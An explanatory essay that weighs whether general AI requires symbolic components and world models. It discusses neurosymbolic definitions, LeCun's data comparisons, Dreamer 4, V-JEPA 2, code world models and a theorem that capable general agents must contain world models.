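In an online discussion called *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter objected that if adding a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. On this view, Marcus's claim holds only because he has made it trivial.

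Marcus can answer that the idea was far from trivial when he proposed it. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could simply build an electric car. The AI researcher François Chollet also says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and that this is the accepted definition. So Marcus did not invent a broad definition to suit himself. But a broad definition still makes the claim easier to satisfy, and people use the word for several quite different arrangements:

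- A symbolic program produces training data or scores answers during training, and the network then works alone.
- A fixed program manages the network, for example by running a search or counting votes.
- The network can call a general tool, such as a Python interpreter.
- A separate component contains exact rules for the task itself, as the planner does in the Tufts robot.

Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The difference matters because a SAT solver does its own logical reasoning, while an interpreter only runs the network's program.

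If any one of the four arrangements is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every modern AI product qualifies, and the claim that general AI will too is safe but uninformative. The claim is much more interesting if it means that a general system needs components with exact rules for its tasks. Grok 4 and Claude Code offer little support for this stronger claim, and the Tufts robot supports it for one puzzle. Marcus himself says that attaching an interpreter to a language model is probably not enough, and that general AI will need much closer integration.

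### Learning at scale

Richard Sutton objects that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that rely on search, learning and large amounts of computation. Critics reply that many of the winners have symbolic parts. Scientific American cites Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. AlphaGo, which beat a Go grandmaster, used a neural network to decide which branches of such a tree to explore.

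These examples are weaker evidence against Sutton's argument than they seem, because search is one of the two methods his essay recommends. A tree of legal chess moves contains the rules but no advice about how to play well. A Python interpreter likewise contains no human theory of any particular subject. Sutton's argument is strongest against components in which experts have written down how to solve a task.

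The recent history of AI mathematics fits this reading. General language models that use Lean have overtaken AlphaProof, a more specialised system. Learning has replaced much of the special machinery for finding proofs, but these models still use Lean's exact rules to check them.

Hand-made structure can also save a lot of data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, studied questions about scenes, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. She says a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A network that recognises the objects and passes them to a symbolic program needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This is a strong practical argument for hybrids, particularly in robotics, where examples are expensive. But it doesn't show that hybrids are necessary, because a pure network reaches the same accuracy with enough data. Mao hopes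 that future systems will invent their own symbols and procedures, which would avoid most of Sutton's objection.

### Training through exact rules

Yann LeCun's complaint that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way networks learn is about a technical problem. Training normally uses gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. A program then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the error to change smoothly. A logical rule gives only true or false, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change its output, and the gradient is zero.

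Reinforcement learning gets around this because it does not need a gradient through the rule. Suppose a model writes proof A with probability 0.3 and proof B with probability 0.7, and a checker gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The expected score is 0.3. A small change in the weights can raise the probability of A to 0.31, and the expected score rises with it, although the checker's verdict on each proof stays the same. In general, if p(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its score,

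gradient of the expected score = average of R(y) × gradient of log p(y)

The average is over answers the model writes. The right side includes only the gradient of the model's probabilities, so R can be any program that returns a number. AlphaProof trained in this general way, with Lean checking its proofs.

Another answer is to make the logic differentiable. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so gradients can pass through the rules. But the rules are then no longer exact, and Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may disobey such rules after training.

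LeCun's objection is therefore wrong if it means that networks can't learn from exact rules. It is stronger as a point about efficiency, because a gradient specifies how to change every weight, while a failed proof may show only that something was wrong. The objection also matters more when the system has to discover the rules itself, because it then has no fixed checker to learn from.

### Proofs written in ordinary language

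If AI needed symbolic components for anything, it would most likely be mathematics. AlphaProof relied on Lean, a formal proof checker, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, but an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard without Lean in 2025.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three researchers who led the project said they decided against Lean because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. One of them, Alex Wei, said that informal reasoning can address much more of the world than people can formalise. The model reasoned for around a hundred minutes and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and unanimously judged it correct. The model failed to solve the sixth problem, but its output stated that it had no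 answer instead of giving a made-up one.

So a formal checker took no part in finding or grading these proofs. Its role in training is less clear. Wei said the early sign of success was progress on tasks that are hard to verify, whereas previous reinforcement learning had concentrated on answers that a program can check. But the team built on OpenAI's existing models and gave few details of its methods, so program-checked answers may well have contributed to earlier training. The system also ran several agents in parallel, which requires an ordinary program to coordinate them. Marcus counts that kind of control as a symbolic technique.

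Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard that year with a Gemini model that worked in ordinary language. MaxProof has since passed the same threshold using a neural network to check its work. These results show that Olympiad mathematics does not require a separate component that applies exact rules of logic. General AI may still need symbolic components, since all these systems may have had symbolic help in training or in the programs around them.

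They also don't show how far unaided networks can be trusted on harder problems. Experts can read an Olympiad proof in full, which nobody can do with a computer-checked proof that runs to millions of lines. Exact checking seems to matter more as proofs grow longer and fewer people can judge them. Noam Brown, another member of the OpenAI team, expects a general system to work better with a formal one, as human mathematicians do.

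### Three senses of "required"

Every general system will very likely contain something symbolic in the broad sense, because interpreters and control programs are useful and easy to add. Their presence would be little evidence that a system needs them. The Olympiad proofs suggest that symbol manipulation can also happen inside a network, since even a proof in ordinary language introduces variables and must use them consistently. If so, Marcus may be right that general systems must manipulate symbols but wrong that they need a separate solver to do it.

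It is harder to say whether developers must train for this ability on purpose. A fair test would be to train a leading model without computer code, formal mathematics or answers scored by a program, then compare it with a normal one. The experiment would be very expensive, and companies that already have a working method have little reason to pay for it.

The claim that designers must build in exact rules for each kind of task has the weakest support. A model with access to a computer can write its own rules when it needs them, as Song and colleagues' models did for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues object that a model can use a tool well without understanding the problem. They compare this to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could give the answer, although the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test understanding. That is a good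 reason to ban tools when measuring reasoning, but general AI is a matter of what a system can do, and an accountant is no less competent for using a spreadsheet. On this evidence, a general system will probably need access to a computer and the judgement to write the right program for it. For a problem about the physical world, that program will be useful only if the system can also predict what its actions will do.

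## What a world model is and how one is learned

To predict what its actions will do, a system needs some approximation of how its environment responds to them. Researchers describe the environment's real behaviour with a transition function:

P(s′ | s, a)

The expression is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in the current state s. The vertical bar means "given". A world model approximates this function, and an agent can use it to compare actions before trying any of them. The full formal version in *From Tokens to States* (2026) also lists the possible states and actions and the probability of starting in each state. World models are useful mainly because none of this includes a goal.

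### A stuck door

Suppose a robot is dealing with a door that sticks. Its world model could be a small table.

| Door now | Action | Chance it is open next | Chance it is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Push | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Closed | Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Open | Pull shut | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Open | Wait | 1 | 0 |

The robot can calculate its chance of opening the door in two moves without touching the door. Each push opens the door with probability 0.8, and the robot can push again if the first push fails. Both pushes fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.96.

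A model-free agent learns which actions lead to the most reward without predicting what else will happen. After enough practice, it might store a value of 0.96 for pushing a closed door with two moves left, and 0.8 for waiting, which leaves time for only one push. With these values, it would choose as well as the robot with the table.

Now the owner wants the door closed after two moves. The same table shows that waiting twice always works, while pushing the door and then pulling it shut if it opens works with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The model-free agent's stored values are still highest for pushing, so it has to learn new ones by trial and error.

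Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that how an environment responds to an action usually does not depend on the task, so one model can serve many tasks. A model-free agent can also take the goal as an input and train on many goals, and may then cope with similar new ones. The table helps most when a goal is unlike any the agent has practised.

The calculation also depends on describing the state properly. Suppose the door doesn't stick, but there is a 20% chance that it is locked. The first push still works with probability 0.8, but a second push never helps, so two pushes also succeed with probability 0.8, not 0.96. The state has to include the lock, which the robot can't see. Most real environments have hidden state like this, which an agent has to infer from what it has observed so far, such as a failed push.

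### Explicit and implicit models

The door table is an explicit world model because a planner can look up predictions in it. It was made by hand, whereas a learned model gets its probabilities from experience, for example by counting how often pushes have worked. The game-playing program AlphaZero searched through future moves using rules its programmers supplied, while MuZero, a later program, searched with a model it had learned.

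A world model can also be implicit, which means that the same information is spread through a network trained to do something else. A model-free agent that has practised with thousands of doors and goals may contain something equivalent to the table, although no part of the agent can be queried about doors. Researchers can only find out whether it does by experiment, and they disagree about how to interpret the results.

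### Hard cases

The definition excludes some things that people associate with knowledge of the world, and includes some that don't look like AI at all.

| Example | World model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program's board and rules | Yes, a hand-made one | A position and a move determine the next position, though the rules don't predict what the opponent will play |
| An encyclopedia | No | It has facts about how things change, but nobody can give it a particular state and action and get back the next state |
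| A list of the books now on a shelf | No | It describes s but gives no way to get to s′ |
| A video generator | Not on its own | It predicts what comes next, but not how that depends on the agent's action |
| A physics simulator | Yes, usually hand-made | It computes the next state from the current one and the forces applied |

Video generators cause the most confusion. A generator trained on films of people at doors will probably show the door opening, because people in films usually open the doors they walk up to. As Zhu explains, such a model averages over what the people in its training data did. It can still be useful for control if a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers which action would turn one predicted frame into the next. But the generator may predict a change that no available action can produce.

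Some products are borderline cases. 蒋 considers World Labs' Marble a generator of 3D video and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 a simulator of video games, and reserves the term "world model" for a mechanism inside an agent. That seems too strict, since an agent can consult a model outside itself, as a driver consults a map. Genie 3 qualifies under the definition here because it responds to actions, although users can only move the camera and press a single button to interact.

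Language models qualify as world models too easily. *From Tokens to States* treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the transition adds the token to the text. This is formally correct and makes every language model a world model, but only of a growing piece of text. It doesn't establish whether the model can also predict what happens to a physical object, such as a door.

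### What researchers mean by the term

Gary Marcus wants a world model to explicitly represent the objects in a situation and the mechanisms that connect them. Yann LeCun cares more about the model's purpose, which is to predict how a system will behave in order to control it. He can't imagine calling something an agent if it can't foresee the consequences of its actions. In a July 2026 lecture, Pascale Fung, who co-founded AMI Labs with LeCun, similarly described a world model as next-step prediction for making decisions. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reproduces the lecture.

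Real systems can meet one of these definitions but not another. A network that predicts robot movements using numbers nobody can interpret would count as a world model for LeCun but not for Marcus. Marcus's running record of who and what is in a situation would be only the state half of a world model for LeCun, without the mechanisms. Others use the term even more loosely. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces world models as systems that "generate, reconstruct, and simulate any possible world", which includes making images for creative users.

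Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term is elastic is therefore partly justified. She adds that researchers have not settled what a world model should include. MIT News quotes the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as calling it a misconception "that there is a single world model in the brain". He thinks people switch between many models to suit the context, task and goal.

Defining a world model as a transition function makes claims about world models easier to test, though it doesn't specify how much a model should cover. If someone says a system has a world model, we can ask which environment it models, which actions it accounts for, and how far ahead its predictions are reliable.

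### Where the idea came from

AI researchers usually trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 he suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best one before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how early AI researchers adopted Craik's idea. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-made model of blocks on a table to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block.

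Hand-made models of this kind failed in more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". A robot can push a door, look at it and push again without predicting anything. This approach works well when mistakes do little harm, but poorly when a single mistake, such as falling down stairs, could wreck the robot.

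Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, had their own tradition of using models. If they don't know the equations that govern a machine, they estimate them from records of how it responded to past commands. They often use the resulting model for model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures what happened and plans again. Many learned world models are now used this way.

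Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a learned model with a neural controller in 1990. In 2018 he and David Ha returned to the idea with much better tools. They trained one network to compress images and another to predict the next compressed image. A controller then practised on these predictions instead of in the real environment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this was the first time such practice had worked at scale from raw images.

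### Practising inside a model

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), develops this design on a much larger scale. It was trained on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including their mouse and keyboard actions. In this video game, players gather materials, make tools and dig for diamonds in a world that is different every time.

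One network compresses each video frame into 256 tokens, which must keep enough information for a decoder to rebuild it. A second network learns to predict the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues then add parts that imitate the recorded players and predict rewards for tasks such as mining iron.

The agent then practises, starting from a recorded moment. It chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again. Reinforcement learning uses the predicted rewards to improve the agent's choices. The agent doesn't play the real game until the test.

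Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games. It was the first agent to do so without practising in the real game. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes on average, so Dreamer 4 is still far from mastering the task. Easier goals give a more informative comparison. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, while an agent that imitated the same recordings using Gemma 3, a model already trained on images and text, did so in 11%.

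Dreamer 4 began by imitating people, although 蒋 reports that it needed no demonstrations, and a fixed list of sub-goals guided it towards the diamonds during the test. Practising inside the world model helped, most of all with the harder steps. Even before that practice, an imitator built on the world model did better than one built on Gemma 3, so learning to predict video was already useful.

Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 directly by having a person play inside it, with the network generating every frame. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to generate large structures the player had not built. Dreamer 4 still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

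Another experiment matters more for general AI because it showed a model learning most of what it knew from video without actions, and very little of the huge amount of video available comes with a record of actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, it got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the actions. In a further test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model still got 76% and 80% of the benefit in two other, very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions.

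### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun thinks learning to reproduce pixels wastes effort. Someone who sees a glass fall expects it to break but doesn't predict where each piece will land. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, parts of each clip are hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, which are lists of numbers, and a predictor uses these to estimate the features of the hidden parts. Unlike pixels, features have no correct values fixed in advance, because the encoder is still learning them. This can lead to collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same features, making the predictions perfect but useless. V-JEPA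 2 avoids this by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the features to be predicted.

At this stage the model had learned about motion but not about the effects of a robot's commands. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To set the robot a task, they show the system a picture of the goal. The planner tries many possible movements in the model and looks for the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture. The robot makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

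Researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model that chooses movements directly, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. But people had given the system pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and had tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

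Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator that they had adapted to predict the effects of robot movements. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and with Cosmos the robot never managed to pick up an object and place it. The result supports LeCun more strongly on the computation saved by predicting features than on the quality of the predictions, because Cosmos was so slow that its planner tried only a tenth as many movements at each stage.

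Hafner doubts that a model should compress the world as much as LeCun wants, and points out that Dreamer 4 also makes its predictions in an abstract space, although it learns that space from pixels. Both sides therefore use abstract predictions, but they disagree about what should determine which details are kept. A model trained to reconstruct images keeps a lot of irrelevant detail, while one trained to predict features may discard something the agent needs, such as whether a door has a lock. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on these models, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

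Newer systems have improved on V-JEPA 2's method. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together and prevents collapse by spreading the features out in a bell-shaped distribution, though it can still plan only a short way ahead. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that learns to suggest sensible actions, so the planner doesn't have to start from random ones. Compared with earlier JEPA models, average success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% when the goal was 100 steps away. The gain came from joining a world model to a policy, which suggests that the choice between model-based and model-free agents is less stark than it looks in the door example.

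### Writing the model as a program

A world model can be a program instead of a neural network. A language model can write the program, which then makes the predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts WorldCoder, an early system of this type, with agents that use a language model to simulate the world at each step. WorldCoder uses the language model to build a simulation once, and a Python interpreter runs it from then on.

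Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied this to board and card games. Their agent first plays a few games making random moves. A language model then uses the written rules and a record of those games to write Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, award points and detect the end of the game.

The first version of the program is often wrong, so the system turns every recorded move into a test. If a player put a counter in column 3, the program must produce the position that followed. When a test fails, the system gives the language model the error and the model revises the program, until it passes every test or the budget runs out. A search algorithm then uses the finished program to look ahead and choose moves.

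Card games are harder because some cards are hidden. The language model also writes a function that guesses a sequence of hidden events, such as how the cards were dealt. To test a guess, the system runs the guessed events through the world model and checks whether they would have produced what the player saw. This rules out impossible deals but doesn't show how likely the remaining ones are.

The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. Four of the games were new, so the agent could not have relied on remembering them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a simpler comparison in which the same language model either played directly or wrote a world model for a search algorithm to use. In Connect Four, the version with the world model won 29 games to 1.

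These programs are learned from observation and make predictions for planning, as LeCun wants, and they consist of explicit symbols, as Marcus wants. People can read them and, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes, replay and verify them separately from the language model. They are a good reason to doubt that world models and symbolic systems are rival routes to general AI.

Like other unit tests, however, these check only the cases they include. If no player castled during random play in chess, a program with the wrong castling rule could pass every test and then lose a game because of it. The written rules help the language model avoid this, but most environments don't come with written rules.

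ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar interactive games that GPT-6 Astra took, has no rulebook either. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game as it explores, checks the model against everything it has seen, simplifies it and uses it to plan. Using the same prompts for every game, the agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with the older GPT-5.4. These results are encouraging, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the public games are the easier ones, and that unknown environments don't usually come with a complete way to verify a model of them.

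Games also have clean rules. *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that WorldCoder assumed the same action always has the same result, and that code models that allow for chance had not been tested in complex random environments. It would be easy to write the door table as a program, but much harder to write a program that predicts how a towel will fold.

### Planning and the growth of errors

An agent can use a world model to plan while it acts, as V-JEPA 2's planner does, or to practise beforehand, as Dreamer 4 does. An agent that plans while acting can adapt immediately to a new goal, but planning takes time at every step. An agent that has practised can act quickly but needs more practice when the goal changes.

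Looking further ahead makes planning harder, partly because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Search algorithms avoid checking them all by concentrating on promising ones. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, samples 800 candidate movements, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. In the comparison with Cosmos, it looked only one movement ahead.

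A world model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts. It predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one, so errors carry forward. Suppose a model of a robot arm adds 1 millimetre of error at each step. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel out and add up to about 7 millimetres after 50 steps. If they all point the same way, they add up to 5 centimetres, enough to miss a cup. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, as can happen when something is tipping over, the total is more than a metre.

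Planners can make this worse, because they search for the action with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that a violent swing of the arm will put the cup on the shelf, the planner will choose the swing. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data and the model predicted their results less reliably.

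Replanning after each movement helps a great deal, because the robot sees where its arm really is and the errors don't build up in the same way. But the planner still chooses each move by looking ahead, and a choice that depends on what happens 50 steps later will rest on a poor prediction. Developers also try to make the models more stable. Assran and colleagues trained theirs partly on its own predictions, so that it learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. When Dreamer 4 generates new frames, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier ones, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in them.

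A code world model doesn't drift in this way. If its rules are right, the board it predicts will still be exact after 50 moves. If a rule is wrong, the first prediction that uses it may be badly wrong. How much an error matters depends on the plan. If a robot has to go through a door, getting the door's colour wrong is harmless, but missing the lock could make the plan fail, even if the colour takes up far more of the picture.

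People avoid much of the problem by not predicting every step. Someone planning a holiday compares flights without imagining the walk to the gate. Hafner calls this ability temporal abstraction and considers it the main thing current world models lack. Both Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 depended on people for it. Dreamer 4 followed a list of sub-goals to get diamonds, and V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the cup in the gripper and then near its destination before it could put the cup down.

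## The argument that general competence requires a world model

Long-range prediction is hard enough that a developer might prefer to build a general agent without a world model. Yann LeCun thinks this can't succeed. LeCun (2022) argued for learned world models in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he restates his reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika. The argument has three steps:

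1. To act well in an unfamiliar situation, a system must predict the consequences of the actions open to it.
2. Most of the world is continuous and noisy, and text leaves out most of how it behaves.
3. A system must therefore learn to predict the world from sensory data and from the results of actions.

If this is right, a general system needs a world model, and training on text won't give it an adequate one.

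### Why LeCun thinks agents must predict

LeCun argues that a system with a world model can plan. It can take a desired state and search for actions that the model predicts will lead there, even in a situation it wasn't trained for. He thinks a pure language model can't do this because it writes its answer one token at a time without comparing alternatives, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may face. Many newer systems generate several answers and select the best. LeCun accepts that this is search, but calls it "very primitive".

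In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program based on the idea that a computer can solve any problem if it can check proposed solutions. But the number of possible solutions usually grew far too quickly for a program to check them all. LeCun's remedy is to search over abstract descriptions of the world rather than over words.

LeCun argues that language models don't make the necessary predictions by pointing to what machines still can't do. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that no robot can do a task without training for it and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. His point is that the teenager has already had more than a decade to learn how objects move. But the comparison shows only that today's systems lack something,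 and a world model is one of several candidates.

In the same talk, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. That is doubtful for mathematics, since the next step of a difficult proof is often hard to predict. The ability to check results exactly is probably a better explanation.

### What text leaves out

A language model predicts the next word by giving every word in a fixed list a probability. LeCun argues that this method doesn't work for video, because nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to all possible next frames. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) gives his example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, so a model that has to guess every pixel produces a blurry average of the possible frames.

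Scientists deal with the same difficulty by leaving out details. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without using the positions of its molecules. LeCun wants AI systems to learn for themselves which details to leave out.

He overstates how badly video prediction fails. Dreamer 4 generates frames well enough for a person to complete most of a set of Minecraft tasks inside it, though it too predicts a compressed version of each frame. The case for abstraction also partly favours text. The sentence "the bottle fell and smashed" already omits the path of every droplet, so text is full of abstractions that people have found useful.

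Text mostly lacks the details that people know without putting them into words, such as how tightly to hold a wet bottle. Missing these details matters a great deal in robotics but very little in accounting, so LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks than for office work. A general system has to do both kinds of work.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often compares the data a child receives with the data a language model receives. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he estimates that a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records the rest of LeCun's calculation, which assumes a million nerve fibres per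 eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the language model.

In July 2026, according to The Next Web, LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and said that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount of data. With the same waking hours, the eyes deliver about 2 megabytes a second rather than the earlier 20. The child's large advantage has disappeared, although LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed. Even 2 megabytes a second may be too high. Some estimates for the optic nerves are between 1 and 10 megabits a second, which would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, less than the text.

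The comparison therefore can't establish that children get more data than language models, though they may get more useful data. One objection is that video is highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network trained this way learns by predicting hidden parts of its data from the rest, without human labels. If the visible part of a scene had no bearing on the hidden part, the network would have nothing to learn.

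That is a good reply, but it doesn't justify the byte count. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives roughly as many bytes as one who spends the hour pouring water between cups, but learns much less about how things behave. The important quantity is how much learnable structure the data contains, which Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity tries to measure and LeCun's calculation doesn't estimate.

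A more serious objection to the comparison is that a person born blind gets none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet can reason as well as anyone else. A general system therefore can't need anything like 10¹⁵ bytes of video.

This doesn't rule out a weaker version of LeCun's claim, because blind children still touch, hear and move things, and notice what happens. LeCun stresses the importance of such experiments, describing eight-month-old babies in high chairs who drop one toy after another to see whether it falls, and who later find a floating helium balloon fascinating. A blind child can run the same experiment by listening for the toy to land.

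How much of this experience a system needs is an open question. V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from very little robot video, but only after training on a huge amount of other video. Many language models also train on images, so counting only their text understates their training data.

### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the claim that acting well requires prediction. They show that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate world model, whatever its design or training.

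The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities don't change over time. The robot with the sticking door is in such an environment.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these, and the depth of a sequence is the number of sub-goals in it. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Its depth is the depth of its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

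In the theorem, an agent is anything that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of d for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least (1 − d) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

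### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an examiner wants to find out how often a push opens the door, but can only set the robot goals and watch its first move. The examiner offers a goal with two alternatives:

- Begin by pushing, and then have at most seven out of ten pushes open the door.
- Begin by waiting, and then have more than seven out of ten pushes open the door.

The robot shuts the door after each successful push. It can't control whether a push works, so the best it can do is commit to the more likely alternative. If each push works with probability 0.8, the chance of more than seven openings is 0.68 and the chance of at most seven is 0.32, so a good robot begins by waiting.

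The examiner then moves the dividing line from seven to eight. The chance of at most eight openings is 0.62, so a good robot now begins by pushing. Because the robot's choice switches at eight, the examiner divides eight by the ten tries and gets 0.8, the probability they wanted to find. In general, the switch comes near the median number of successes, which is close to the number of tries multiplied by the probability of success.

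The robot doesn't have to be perfect. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other. With ten pushes, the two are never that close at any dividing line, so the robot still switches at eight. The examiner can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the agent by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

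### How accurate the model must be

The examiner's estimate of a probability P has a limited error:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Here n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent meets the failure rate d. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the first move adds one more. A goal with five tries therefore has depth 11, and one with 50 tries has depth 101.

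For an event with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 11, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 9), or about 0.24. The table gives this limit for other cases with the same failure rate.

| True probability | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |

An agent that can handle deeper goals must have a more accurate model, even if it usually fails. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 901, its model must estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.075, the same accuracy required of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101.

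The theorem is less informative about rare events. Suppose one push in a hundred snaps the door handle. At depth 101 the error can be as large as 0.015, which exceeds the 0.01 probability itself, so the agent could treat a broken handle as impossible and still meet the standard. This gap is serious in practice because rare events include many of the accidents a robot most needs to foresee. The theorem also doesn't cover irreparable damage, since it assumes the agent can always return to any earlier state.

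### Agents with immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action need not contain a world model, even if it acts perfectly. If someone asks the robot to have the door open after one move, it has to know that pushing is better than waiting, but not whether a push works 80% or 30% of the time.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then as good as any other, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. Longer goals make the probabilities matter, because the agent has to compare the chances of whole sequences of events.

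### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then used a simplified form of the procedure to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper goals also reduced the error, up to a point. For the agents with the most training, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then leveled off. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

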